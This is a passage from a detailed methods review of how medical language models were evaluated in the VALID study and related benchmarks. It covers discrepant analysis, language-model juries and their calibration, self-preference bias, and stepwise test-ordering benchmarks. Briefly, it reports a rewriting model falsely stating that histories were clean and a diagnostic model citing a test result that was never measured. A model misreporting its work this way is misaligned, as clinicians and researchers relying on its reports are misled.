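Laboratory researchers had this problem with tests for infection. They used to judge new tests for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted bacterium, against culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a swab. Culture rarely gives a false alarm but misses some infections, so a more sensitive test looked wrong each time it found one that culture had missed. From the 1980s, researchers tried to correct for this with discrepant analysis, in which they used a third test only on the specimens where the first two disagreed and accepted its result. In VALID, the models correspond to the new test, the expert panel to culture and the senior doctors to the third test.

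In *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, Hadgu (1996) showed that the method overstates a new test's accuracy even when the third test is perfect. In *Discrepant analysis*, Hadgu (1999) called the method unscientific because the new test's results determine which specimens are retested, and a new test should have no part in deciding who has the disease. In *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, Lipman and Astles (1998) found that the bias usually favours the new test.

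Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, show the effect on specimens from 324 patients at clinics in China and Taiwan. The new test detected a chlamydia protein, and the third test was PCR, which copies DNA until there is enough to detect. They calculated the new test's sensitivity in three ways:

- **Culture alone:** the new test found 20 of 23 infections, or 87%.
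- **PCR on the ten disputed specimens only:** it found 24 of 26, or 92%.
- **PCR on every specimen that was negative on culture, with a positive result on either test counted as infection:** it found 24 of 29, or 83%.

The third calculation counted two infections among the 294 specimens that were negative on both the new test and culture. With nine, the sensitivity would have fallen to 67%. So checking only the disputed results made the new test look better than it had against culture, but checking the agreed results as well made it look worse.

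The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) calls discrepant analysis, which rechecks only the cases where two tests disagree, "a more complicated wrong solution". In its worked example, 220 people take a new test and an older one. The tests disagree on nine people, and a perfect third test agrees with the new test on eight of them. The new test therefore appears to make 1 error and the older test 8. But both tests are also wrong on seven other people, so the true totals are 8 errors for the new test and 15 for the older one. Settling every dispute correctly gives the difference between the totals (8 − 1 = 7), but not the totals themselves.

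FDA mainly objects to researchers using the third test to correct the original results and then recalculating accuracy. This can only raise agreement, even if the third test is a coin flip. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* (2026) still does this, reporting that agreement on positive results "improved" to 95.3% after extra testing of 62 disputed results, 34 of which stayed unresolved. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026), a third test agreed with the new one in 55 of 86 disputes, but the researchers changed none of the original results because they could not tell which test was right.

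Bassett and colleagues left their 300-case scores unchanged and reported the 20 cases separately, which avoids the FDA's main objection. They call the comparison indicative because they did not draw the cases at random. The 20 cases still do not measure how much better the models are.

### What winning most disputes implies

In the earlier example, the panel errs in 10% of cases, and the models' shared answer, counted as one opinion, is wrong in 5%. We can also use these error rates to predict how a perfect arbiter would rule.

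share of disputes won by the models = 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 4.5) = 68%

The models would win about 14 of 20 disputes, even though they are only five percentage points more accurate. The table shows the same calculation for other error rates.

| Panel errs in | Models err in | Difference in accuracy | Share of all cases in dispute | Disputes won by the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 2 points | 6% | 67% |
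| 10% | 5% | 5 points | 14% | 68% |
| 20% | 10% | 10 points | 26% | 69% |
| 10% | 10% | None | 18% | 50% |

In the first three rows, the models win about two-thirds of the disputes, although the difference in accuracy ranges from two to ten points. The share they win depends mainly on the ratio between the two error rates. To calculate the difference in accuracy, researchers also need to know how often disputes occur in an ordinary sample of patients, and they cannot estimate that from the 20 most extreme disputes out of 300.

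Luck can also affect results from so few cases. If the models and the panel were equally accurate, the models would still win at least 14 of 20 disputes about 6% of the time. VALID graded the answers on a scale instead of naming a winner for each case, so this calculation does not apply directly to its scores, but it also had only 20 cases.

### Arbiters who have read the answers

The calculation assumes that the arbiter is always right. In the laboratory, a third test that works in the same way as the new one tends to agree with it. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* (2017) covers four studies that used PCR-based tests to settle disputes about another PCR-based test. When the new test had found a germ that the standard methods missed, the third test generally found it too.

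The senior doctors did not work like the models, but they had the models' answers in front of them. Suppose that the models and the panel are equally accurate, so each deserves to win half of the disputes. The senior doctors always recognise the models' answer when it is right, but when the panel is right, they are wrongly persuaded by the models in 36% of cases:

share won by the models = 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.36 = 68%

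As before, accuracy did not differ. Nobody knows whether the senior doctors were persuaded this often, or at all.

The senior doctors could also have favoured colleagues whose reasoning was familiar, in which case the models' actual lead would be larger than the published scores suggest. For example, if the models should have won 68% of the disputes but the senior doctors wrongly backed the panel in 30% of those, the models would win only 48% and appear roughly tied with the panel.

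There are two reasons to think that a lean towards the models was more likely. First, models that give the same answer look like independent opinions but are not. Bassett and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.59 between pairs of models' case-by-case scores, and the OpenAI models were the most alike. Some of this correlation may come from the panel's own errors, which would lower all the models' scores on the same cases.

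The other reason is how VALID scored the cases. The senior doctors wrote a full set of diagnoses, and the jury compared every answer with it. The senior doctors could have agreed with the panel on the main illness and still added a kidney injury or an anaemia they noticed in a model's list. Each addition would raise the models' scores and lower the panel's.

### Errors that both sides make

The senior doctors reviewed only cases where the panel and the models disagreed, so they could not catch any mistake that both had made. VALID probably contains such mistakes, because the panel and the models worked from the same ward notes and radiology reports.

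Shared errors also make the winning side look better than it is. Suppose again that the panel errs in 10% of cases and the models in 5%, but that the panel also makes every mistake the models make. The two then disagree only in the 5% of cases where the panel alone is wrong, so the models win every dispute despite misdiagnosing one patient in 20.

### A tie-breaker that could settle the question

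The first change would be to have the senior doctors diagnose each case from the record alone and lock that diagnosis before seeing any other. They could then read the panel's answer and the models' answer, unlabelled, in random order and edited into the same format, and record any changes they wanted to make to their own diagnosis. Keeping both versions, as in two of the studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed, would show how often the answers changed their minds.

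The senior doctors also need cases on which the models and the panel agreed, mixed in with the disputes so that they cannot tell which is which. When a study cannot apply the best test to everyone, FDA suggests using it on all the disputed results and a random sample of the agreed ones, then adjusting for the sampling. Alonzo and Pepe found that the sample need not be large, since retesting half of the specimens that were negative on both chlamydia tests, instead of all of them, increased the standard error of the sensitivity by only 15%.

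At the error rates in the example, a study would need about 60 disputes to have a good chance of telling a 68% share from an even split. Finding that many would take about 430 randomly drawn admissions, with the models and the panel agreeing on the other 370. If the senior doctors reviewed all the disputes and 120 of the agreed cases, and found three shared errors among the 120, the estimate would be about nine shared errors in all 370. At VALID's $40 per case, their 180 reviews would cost about $7,200, in addition to the first panels. The researchers would also have to define in advance how different two lists of diagnoses must be to count as a dispute.

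Settling some disputes requires evidence that nobody had at discharge. The FDA accepts clinical follow-up as part of a reference standard, and in a dispute between tuberculosis and lung cancer, a later biopsy or the response to several months of treatment would often be more convincing than another opinion. The outpatient scans that VALID left out could now help judge the disputed cases. Follow-up would not resolve every dispute. For example, a patient who recovered after going home on both antibiotics and heart-failure drugs may have needed only one of them.

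## Language models as graders

Three language models graded nearly everything in VALID, including the answers in the 20 disputed cases. The ten models under test gave 2,734 answers, and the ward supplied 300 diagnoses. Each model answer needed four grades and each ward diagnosis needed three, so Bassett and colleagues needed 11,836 scores. The specialists had time to grade 330 answers, about a ninth as many as the study had to cover.

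Machine grading also made mistakes easier to correct. When the team discovered that the models had worked from unreadable radiology reports, it reran every case and had the jury grade the new answers. Having specialists grade every case again would hardly have been practical.

### How the jury worked

The jurors were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus. The team wanted models from different companies and kept these three to stay consistent with its earlier gradings. Each juror received one answer at a time with the expert panel's diagnosis, but not the patient's record or the identity of the answer's author. It gave a whole-number grade from 1 to 5 on each scale, with reasons, and the team averaged the three jurors' grades.

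The two VALID papers differ on whether the jurors also saw the specialists' written reasoning. Bassett and colleagues write that they did not, while Rouillard and colleagues, who studied the jury in detail, write that each juror received it. The second account is more likely to be right, because jurors could not grade how well a model's explanation matched the specialists' without reading both. The re-score panels, which the team set up to mimic the jury, also got the reasoning.

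If the jurors did not see it, the reasoning grade would mean little, because they could only have checked whether the explanation led to the right disease.

To test the jurors' consistency, the team had each of them grade the same three answers 30 times. On the diagnosis scale, o3's grades had a standard deviation of 0.26 points, and the other two jurors' grades about 0.45. Some of the variation came from borderline answers, which a juror might grade 3 in half the runs and 4 in the other half. Rouillard and colleagues compare these figures with 0.92 for human panels, but the human figure measures variation between two different pairs of doctors. The jurors' figures measure only how much each juror varies when it repeats the same task, which doesn't show whether its grades are correct.

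### A strict grader with a similar order

Specialists graded 330 answers, so the jury's grades can be compared with theirs. The second column of the table shows how far the jury's average grade was below the specialists' average.

| Grade | Jury stricter by | Spearman correlation with specialists | Weighted kappa | Weighted kappa after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
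| Differential | 1.3 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Clinical reasoning | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Patient safety | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The jury was about one point stricter than the specialists on every scale. Of the three jurors, o3 was the most lenient. Strictness lowers kappa but not the Spearman correlation, so the jury matched the specialists' rankings of the answers more closely than their marks.

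Nobody knows whose scores were at the right level. The specialists may have been generous because they had just studied the patient and could see why a model had gone wrong. The re-score panels, which like the jury saw only the two texts, were also stricter than the first panels, by 0.1 to 0.7 points.

After calibration, the comparison between the jury and the re-score panels favours the jury more than it should, because the team used the first panels' grades to correct the jury's strictness but did not do the same for the re-score panels.

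Rouillard and colleagues also checked whether the jury ranked eight of the models in the same order as the specialists did. They used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair and runs from −1 (every pair reversed) to 1 (every pair in the same order). The jury's tau was about 0.8, which means that it agreed with the specialists on the order of roughly 25 of the 28 pairs. The specialists' own ranking was uncertain, because they had graded at most 54 answers from any one model, and each model's answers concerned different patients.

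A bigger weakness is that the specialists never graded GPT-5.1, the model that ranked first. The 300 model answers they marked included none from GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet or Grok 4.1, and only three from GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5.1's first place therefore depends entirely on the jury. All three jurors separately put GPT-5.1 first and the ward last, so it is unlikely that one odd juror decided the result.

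### Dangerous answers that a grader passes as safe

A grader's worst mistake is to call a dangerous answer safe. Rouillard and colleagues counted how often other graders gave far higher ratings to answers that the specialists had graded 1 or 2 for safety. The jury did so for 4.2% of these answers and the re-score panels for 16.7%.

Rouillard and colleagues call the difference significant, but it comes from very few cases. The percentages fit 4 errors in 95 answers for the jury and 2 in 12 for the re-score panels. If both had the same underlying error rate, the re-score panels would do at least this much worse by chance about 13% of the time.

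The count also assumes the specialists were right whenever they saw danger. But one pair marked a model down for omitting tuberculosis when the model had listed it, so a juror who gave that answer a high safety grade was probably correct.

### Mistakes that jurors share

Averaging several graders helps most when they make different mistakes. The VALID figures suggest that the jurors mostly made the same ones. After calibration, each juror's diagnosis grades had a root mean squared error of 1.04 to 1.06 points against the specialists' grades. If the jurors' errors had been independent, averaging three jurors would have cut this error to about 0.6 points, but it fell only to 1.00.

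A formula from survey statistics expresses this as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

The drop from about 1.05 to 1.00 implies a correlation of about 0.87 between the jurors' errors, so the three jurors were equivalent to about 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.87), or 1.1, independent jurors. Some of that correlation comes from the specialists, because if they gave an answer an odd grade, all three jurors' grades would differ from it in the same direction.

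Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the same formula on a larger jury. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs supported the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the equivalent above 2.6. The majority of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Nine equally accurate judges with independent errors would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. These were general language tasks, and VALID's jurors had a reference diagnosis to compare with, so the figures may not carry over to medicine.

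A majority vote of several models sometimes grades medical text better than its individual members do. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), senior physicians picked three facts that a good discharge summary must contain for each of 30 patients at Stanford. Ten models then voted on whether each machine-written summary contained each fact. For one of the two summary-writing systems, the models' majority vote agreed with that of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, and most of the ten models did worse alone. One physician compared with the other six averaged 0.67. For the other system, the models' majority vote was only two points ahead of a single physician.

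The difference may come from what the models were asked to judge. If one model overlooks a sentence in a summary, other models will probably not overlook the same one. VALID's jurors had to decide how many marks to deduct for omitting a kidney injury, and models with similar training may well share an opinion about that.

Shared opinions affect the ranking of models less than the level of their scores. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how well models support people in a mental health crisis, used the trio of judges, out of 455 possible, that agreed best with clinicians. A second trio with no judge in common ranked the models almost identically (correlation 0.996).

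### Jurors who were also contestants

All three jurors were among the ten models under test, so each of them graded its own answers.

Rouillard and colleagues tested for favouritism with a regression that compared the grades jurors gave their own company's models with the grades they gave others, adjusting for case difficulty. The estimated bonus for a juror's own company was 0.04 points for diagnosis, 0.04 for safety, 0.02 for reasoning and less than 0.01 for the differential. All four estimates are positive, but their 95% intervals include zero. On S3, the bonus is about 0.03 points from one juror and 0.01 after averaging with the other two. Even at the top of the intervals, the averaged bonus would be under 0.03, too small to explain GPT-5.1's lead of 0.11 over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

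This test cannot detect a preference that all three jurors share, such as a liking for text that sounds like a language model's. Such a preference would hardly affect the models' ranking, but it would widen their lead over the ward, whose diagnoses were the only ones written by doctors. Hiding who wrote each diagnosis gives little protection, because a short ward note without reasoning is easy to distinguish from a model's answer.

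The specialists' grades could be used to check whether the jury favours the models. If the jury were stricter than the specialists by one point for models but by a point and a half for the ward, it would be biased against the ward. But the specialists graded only 30 ward diagnoses. The jury's grade typically differs from theirs by about one point per answer, so 30 answers are enough to estimate its strictness towards the ward only to within about 0.4 points. That margin is almost as large as the models' average lead on the diagnosis grade, which is 0.42.

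### Calibration by isotonic regression

The team used isotonic (order-preserving) regression to raise the jury's grades to the specialists' level. The method replaces each juror grade with the average grade that specialists gave to the same answers, and a higher juror grade never becomes a lower calibrated one.

Suppose that specialists and one juror have both graded the same 100 answers:

| Juror's grade | Number of answers | Specialists' average grade | Calibrated grade |
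|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 20 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 30 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 20 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The second and third rows are out of order because the specialists gave a higher average score to the answers the juror had graded 2 than to those it had graded 3. The method merges the two groups and gives both the combined average, (20 × 3.5 + 20 × 3.3) ÷ 40 = 3.4. The other rows keep the specialists' averages.

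Suppose the juror grades one model's four answers 4, 5, 4 and 2, and another model's 3, 2, 1 and 4. The raw averages are 3.75 and 2.50. Calibration changes the first model's grades to 4.3, 4.8, 4.3 and 3.4, which average 4.2, and the second model's to 3.4, 3.4, 2.4 and 4.3, which average about 3.4. The first model still leads, but by about 0.8 points instead of 1.25. After calibration, no answer can score below 2.4.

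Bassett and colleagues fitted 12 such curves, one for each juror on each scale, using all 330 answers. As a check, they refitted the curves five times, leaving out a different fifth of the answers each time, and the curves barely changed. Calibration necessarily removed the average gap between the jury's and the specialists' grades, and it cut the typical error on the diagnosis grade from 1.4 points to 1.0. A single calibrated grade is still a rough guide, but an average over 300 cases is much steadier, as long as the errors are not biased towards one model.

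*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) makes a similar correction, applying isotonic regression to each judge's scores for written summaries. For EDBench-CP, Wu and colleagues instead rewrote the judge's instructions, and its average bias relative to one physician's scores fell from −0.32 to −0.03 points.

Bassett and colleagues report that calibration shrinks the gap between the best and worst scores from 29% to 13%. Those percentages match the gap between GPT-5.1's score and the ward's score on the Discordant subset, the lowest in their table. Among the ten models alone, the gap shrinks from 14% to 6%.

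They attribute the shrinkage to the upper limit of the scale. Calibration raises every grade, but none can go above 5, so low grades rise more than high ones.

Random error by the jurors also shrinks the gaps. In the example, the answers that the juror graded 2 include both poor answers and good ones that the juror misjudged, and calibration gives all of them 3.4. That score is too high for a weak model's poor answers and too low for a strong model's good ones. GPT-5.1's true lead over the ward is therefore probably a little larger than the calibrated 0.44 points.

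The curves also don't adjust for who wrote an answer. If the jurors graded the ward diagnoses more harshly than the model answers, a curve fitted to 300 model answers and 30 ward diagnoses would leave most of that bias in place.

### Three frontier judges and 9,217 physician scores

VALID tested one jury on one task, while Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, tested several judges on five. They assembled GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave in seven earlier studies to answers written by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. They had language models grade the same answers with the same scoring instructions.

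The tasks were listing diagnoses for difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, explaining a diagnosis (marked out of 19), deciding on treatment and next steps, writing a consultation note, and diagnosing real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. For the first and last tasks, a judge counted as agreeing with the physicians if its grade was within one point of theirs on a scale from 0 to 5. For the others, the two grades could differ by at most 10% of the maximum score. The table gives the percentage of answers on which each judge agreed. The last column shows PrecepTron, a judge that Buckley and colleagues trained.

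| Task | Physicians with one another | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-32B | PrecepTron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published hard cases | 92 | 87 | 74 | 83 | 82 | 92 |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 67 | 30 | 28 | 68 | 46 | 61 |
| Treatment decisions | 95 | 71 | 84 | 80 | 72 | 80 |
| Consultation notes | 77 | 75 | 82 | 78 | 76 | 81 |
| Emergency patients | 88 | 87 | 91 | 86 | 87 | 91 |

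On each task except treatment decisions and the published hard cases, at least one of the three frontier judges (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini) agreed with the physicians as well as the physicians agreed with one another. On diagnostic reasoning, Gemini and the physicians both gave an average of 74% of the available marks, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%.

The judges were also inconsistent in how strictly they graded. Claude gave lower marks than the physicians on the published cases (71% against 88%) and higher marks on the emergency cases (82% against 78%). VALID's one-point correction is therefore specific to its own jurors, scales and specialists, and applying it in another study could make that study's scores less accurate.

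On diagnostic reasoning, the average of the three judges agreed with physicians on 44% of answers, compared with 68% for Gemini alone, because the two stricter judges pulled the scores down. VALID calibrated each judge before averaging, which should prevent this. Like Rouillard and colleagues, Buckley and colleagues found no systematic tendency for judges to favour their own answers.

### Training a small judge

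PrecepTron is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B, an open model small enough to run on one 80-gigabyte graphics card inside a hospital. Buckley and colleagues trained it with LoRA, which keeps the model's original weights fixed and adjusts a small set of added ones. They trained a separate version for each scoring scale, using physicians' scores from 2 to 46 cases, and tested each on cases left out of its training.

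Training raised agreement with physicians on all five tasks by 4 to 15 points. On diagnostic reasoning, training on 93 scored answers from two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%, compared with 67% among the physicians themselves. PrecepTron agreed with physicians at least as much as they agreed with one another on three tasks, but it remained 15 points behind on treatment decisions. Gemini still did better than PrecepTron on diagnostic reasoning, and Claude did better on treatment decisions.

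Putting five scored examples in the prompt was less reliable. It helped on some tasks but lowered agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. Automatic prompt optimisation lowered agreement on treatment decisions from 72% to 63%. Buckley and colleagues compared training with prompting but did not try a simple curve like VALID's, which might have helped the frontier judges that were mainly too strict.

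A poor judge can still have high percentage agreement with physicians. Physicians gave most answers high marks, so a judge that always gives a high mark will often agree with them. To prevent this, Buckley and colleagues repeated examples with rarer scores in the training data. Without that step, agreement on consultation notes hardly changed, but weighted kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51 because the judge shifted towards the most common grades. On the emergency cases, training raised agreement from 87% to 91% but lowered kappa from 0.68 to 0.60, so PrecepTron may have become worse at telling good answers from bad ones on these cases.

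In a further test, PrecepTron regraded the answers from five published studies, excluding the cases it had trained on. Its grades reproduced the main findings of all five, including how the chatbots and physicians ranked.

### Solving a case from its first forty words

An automatic grader allows experiments that would otherwise need thousands of human grades. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 longer and longer openings of each case, starting with only 10 tokens, and had PrecepTron grade the diagnoses at every step. They used 50 of the journal's cases published from 2025 onwards, after GPT-5's training data ended. A full case is about 1,600 tokens long.

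Given 50 tokens or fewer (about 40 words), GPT-5 solved 21 of 50 cases (42%) when the right diagnosis could appear anywhere in its list of ten. It solved 7 (14%) when the diagnosis had to be in the top three and 6 (12%) when it had to be first. Its score was three and a half times as high under the most lenient rule as under the strictest.

Given only the words "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this" from one case, GPT-5 correctly put an inflammation of the brain caused by antibodies first on its list. With no symptoms to reason from, it presumably relied on knowing which diseases young women have in the cases this journal chooses to publish. The same guess would seldom be right on an ordinary ward.

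Another solved case shows that the grader was lenient too. A 70-year-old woman had a racing heart and fatigue, and GPT-5 suggested three heart-rhythm problems. The true diagnosis was an abnormal passage between the gullet and the sac around the heart, a complication of an earlier procedure to treat her heart rhythm. PrecepTron gave full marks, although a doctor who followed GPT-5's list could have missed a life-threatening condition. Buckley and colleagues call this a borderline judgement that may reflect the leniency of the physicians PrecepTron learned from. Without this case, the top-3 result falls to 12%.

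On the reasoning scale, a fluent answer could also score well while being wrong, because it earned marks for proposing plausible diseases with evidence for and against them. GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the marks within 50 tokens in all four diagnostic reasoning cases, but in three of them the right diagnosis was not among its three suggestions.

A high score under a lenient rule is therefore weak evidence of how much a model learned from reading the case. Researchers could measure this by also grading the answer a model gives after reading only the first line, and reporting both scores. VALID is stricter about long lists of possible conditions, but calibration adjusts its scores to match the specialists' more generous marking, so GPT-5.1's calibrated S3 of 4.01 partly reflects that generosity.

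### What a calibrated jury takes from its panel

VALID's jury depends on the expert panels both for the diagnoses it compares every answer with and for the grades that set the level of its scores.

An isotonic calibration curve can correct a juror that marks every answer a point too low, but it cannot reverse the order of two answers. If a juror penalises a missed HIV infection no more than a missed anaemia, calibration will not fix that. Training of the kind that produced PrecepTron can change the order, because the judge learns from examples which errors the physicians on the panel penalise. Buckley and colleagues note that their judge also "inherits that panel's scoring preferences and biases".

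Neither method gives the jury what the specialists learned from the patient's file. The specialists could give a low safety grade because the patient was young or a scan report looked doubtful, while the jurors saw only the resulting texts. Giving the jurors the whole record would help, but they could then prefer their own diagnosis to the panel's.

A jury also cannot correct a mistake in the panel's diagnosis, and neither can calibration. Similarly, PrecepTron's success with the five published studies shows that the judge can stand in for the physicians who did the original grading, but other physicians might have graded differently.

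Buckley and colleagues suggest that anyone building a language model judge have physicians score 50 to 100 answers from weak and strong sources, with at least two physicians scoring each answer to show how far humans agree. They also suggest testing the judge on cases it has not seen, and checking whether it favours long answers, machine-written answers or its own company's models. VALID did well on quantity and variety, with 330 graded answers from 23 models and the ward. But each pair of specialists gave one joint grade, and a second panel regraded only 30 of the answers.

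A judge's dependence on one panel can be useful. Buckley and colleagues point out that researchers could retrain a judge on scores from different physicians, such as specialists instead of generalists or doctors from another country, and check whether a study's conclusions still hold. For VALID, doctors from a small district hospital could grade 100 of the same answers, and the team could refit its curves to their grades. Testing the reference diagnoses would still require someone to reread the records.

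## The whole record against evidence released step by step

A finished record contains the results of other people's decisions. In the invented pneumonia case, a senior doctor had to think of ordering the heart ultrasound. A model given the full record has to understand the ultrasound report, but it does not have to doubt the first diagnosis or think of the test. Researchers can estimate how much this helps by hiding the results and releasing each one only when the model requests it.

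### Chest-pain visits replayed on request

EDBench-CP, the chest-pain test whose rubric requires the cause of the pain first, works this way. Wu and colleagues built it from 9,302 emergency visits in MIMIC-IV, the Boston database, all by patients who had chest pain and were admitted to the hospital. They excluded injuries but did not otherwise select patients by final diagnosis, and the 94 most common diagnoses cover only half of the visits.

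The model starts with what staff knew when the patient arrived: age, sex, main complaint, pain score, first vital signs and the patient's account of the illness. It then takes one action at a time. Past diagnoses, the physical examination and later vital signs are free. Tests have prices based on what Medicare, the US public insurer, pays: $15 for an ECG, $33 for a chest X-ray, $45 for a blood draw, $197 for a heart ultrasound and $281 for a CT scan of the chest arteries. The program returns the patient's real result and adds the price to a running total that the model can see. The model submits its diagnoses when it judges that it has enough evidence, and no later than step 20.

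The stored ECGs and scans run from one hour before arrival to six hours after the patient left the emergency department, and the blood results to twelve hours after. "Everything" in this test therefore means the emergency work-up, which is much less than the full admission record given to VALID's models.

### Taking the answer out of the history

The only written history in MIMIC-IV is in the discharge summary, whose author already knew how the case had ended and often revealed the diagnosis. One history includes the words "started on heparin for possible NSTEMI". Heparin is a blood thinner and an NSTEMI is a type of heart attack, so a model given this sentence at the start would have little need to order tests.

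Wu and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, rewrite each history as a doctor could have written it when the patient arrived. The model kept symptoms, risk factors and earlier illnesses, and cut test results, diagnoses and treatment from the current visit. It removed test results from 8,356 of the 9,275 histories (90%) and diagnoses from 4,754 (51%). Sometimes it reported that a history was clean but had left in, word for word, information it should have cut, so a rule-based program checked every history and sent faulty ones back to the model up to twice.

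Fainter hints can remain after the rewriting. One man's history notes no earlier clots, recent travel or immobility, which doctors ask about when they suspect a lung clot, and he did have one. The hint is weak because doctors ask many patients with chest pain the same questions. Qwen3.8-27B wrote the histories and was also one of the ten models tested, but this probably helped it little, because all ten scored about the same when given only the histories.

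### One visit solved and one missed

The man with the clot was 55. He walked into the emergency department with a pulse of 124 and chest pain that he rated 10 out of 10. For three weeks the pain had come on after about a block of walking and eased with rest. Qwen3.8-27B solved his case in four steps:

1. It suspected a heart attack and ordered an ECG ($15). The machine's report mentioned a possible old heart attack but no sign of a major one in progress.
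2. It ordered troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases ($45). The level was too low to detect. The same blood sample showed a D-dimer, a by-product of dissolving clots, of 2,062 against an upper limit of 500.
3. It switched its leading suspicion to a lung clot and ordered a CT scan of the chest arteries ($281). The scan showed clots in every lobe of the lungs and strain on the right side of the heart.
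4. It diagnosed a lung clot with heart strain, for a total of $341, and scored 5 out of 5.

The model received the D-dimer result without asking for it, because any blood order returns every result from that sample. Wu and colleagues set this rule to avoid rewarding models for guessing the cheapest name for the same blood draw. The result was there because a doctor in Boston had ordered the test, probably with a clot in mind. So the model benefited from the treating doctors' suspicions, even in a test that withholds evidence until the model asks for it.

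The same model failed with a 60-year-old woman on dialysis whose troponin was 39 times the upper limit. Kidney failure can keep troponin high, so doctors repeat the test to see whether the level is rising. The model's output mentioned the need to check for a rise, but the model ordered a chest X-ray instead and never repeated the troponin test. It later cited a normal result for another heart enzyme that nobody had measured. After spending $93, it diagnosed chest pain unrelated to the heart, although the patient was having a heart attack. It diagnosed the heart attack when it received all the evidence at once.

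### Orders for tests that nobody did

If a model orders a test that the Boston doctors never did, the program replies that no result is available, charges the full price anyway and flags the request. Such requests made up 11% of Qwen3.8-27B's orders and 60% of those from Hulu-Med-30A3, a model adapted to medicine. Hulu-Med often ordered the same missing test, usually a CT scan, until it ran out of steps, and 84% of its spending went to requests that returned no result.

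Repeating a failed order is clearly a mistake, but a first order for a test that isn't in the record may not be. A second troponin test might have been the right choice even though the doctors skipped it, and in a real hospital it would have produced a result. The cost figures therefore partly measure how well a model predicts which tests the Boston doctors ordered. A model told that there was no CT scan can also infer that the doctors were not worried enough to order one.

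### What the evidence is worth

A low score in a stepwise test can mean that the model ordered the wrong tests or that it misread the right ones. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues tested each model on the same patients under three conditions. In the "blind" condition, the model sees only the information from arrival and answers immediately. In the "gated" condition, it has to request the evidence. In the "oracle" condition, it receives the entire emergency work-up at once. They then calculated how much of the possible gain each model achieved by itself:

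fraction realised = (gated − blind) ÷ (oracle − blind)

Suppose a model averages 2.0 blind, 3.2 gated and 3.6 with all the evidence. The evidence adds 1.6 points, and the model gained 1.2 of them through its own requests, so the fraction is 1.2 ÷ 1.6, or 75%.

Most of the ten models recovered between 40% and 80% of the gain. Qwen3.8-27B recovered 74% and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 64%. Gemma-4-31B recovered only 27%, although it spent 98% of the cost of ordering every available test once. It did about as well as the best models when given all the evidence, so its difficulty was mostly in choosing tests.

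The fraction does not show how good a model is. A model that scores 2.0 blind, 2.6 gated and 2.8 with all the evidence also realises 75%, but it reads that evidence badly. The oracle scores may also be too low, because Wu and colleagues limited the blind and oracle answers to two sentences of reasoning but let models in the gated condition reason before every request. If longer reasoning would have raised the oracle scores, the true fractions are smaller.

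Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, made an earlier comparison of this kind with MIMIC-CDM, a set of 2,400 patients from the same Boston database. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). Three models built on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, diagnosed 59% to 68% of the patients correctly when given all the information. When the models had to request it, they got 46% to 55% right, and each model's accuracy fell by 11 to 13 percentage points. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, report that Qwen-3.5, a much newer model, reached 83.8% on the same patients while gathering its own evidence.

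Most of the value of a full record comes from a few tests. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a program called Decision2Care on 546 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, covering 12 diseases. The program gives a probability for each option on a fixed list, rather than writing text, and acts on the result. It was right in 59.3% of cases from the history alone, in 59.4% when it could order tests but had no history, and in 86.5% when it had both.

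They then removed one kind of evidence at a time and repeated the diagnosis. Removing CT reports lowered accuracy by 24 points among the patients who had them, and removing ultrasound reports lowered it by 16. Removing the routine blood tests, the physical examination or the vital signs changed it by no more than 1.3 points. In patients with pancreatitis, removing two pancreatic enzyme results lowered accuracy by 54 points, and removing anything else made no difference. A full record is therefore valuable mainly because someone ordered the one or two tests that suited that patient.

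An imaging report can also mislead. Decision2Care made a confident but wrong diagnosis in four cases, and Bao and colleagues traced each error to a single report. One patient had pancreatitis, but the ultrasound report described the findings as compatible with an inflamed gallbladder, and the program gave that as its diagnosis.

### Ten models on 400 visits

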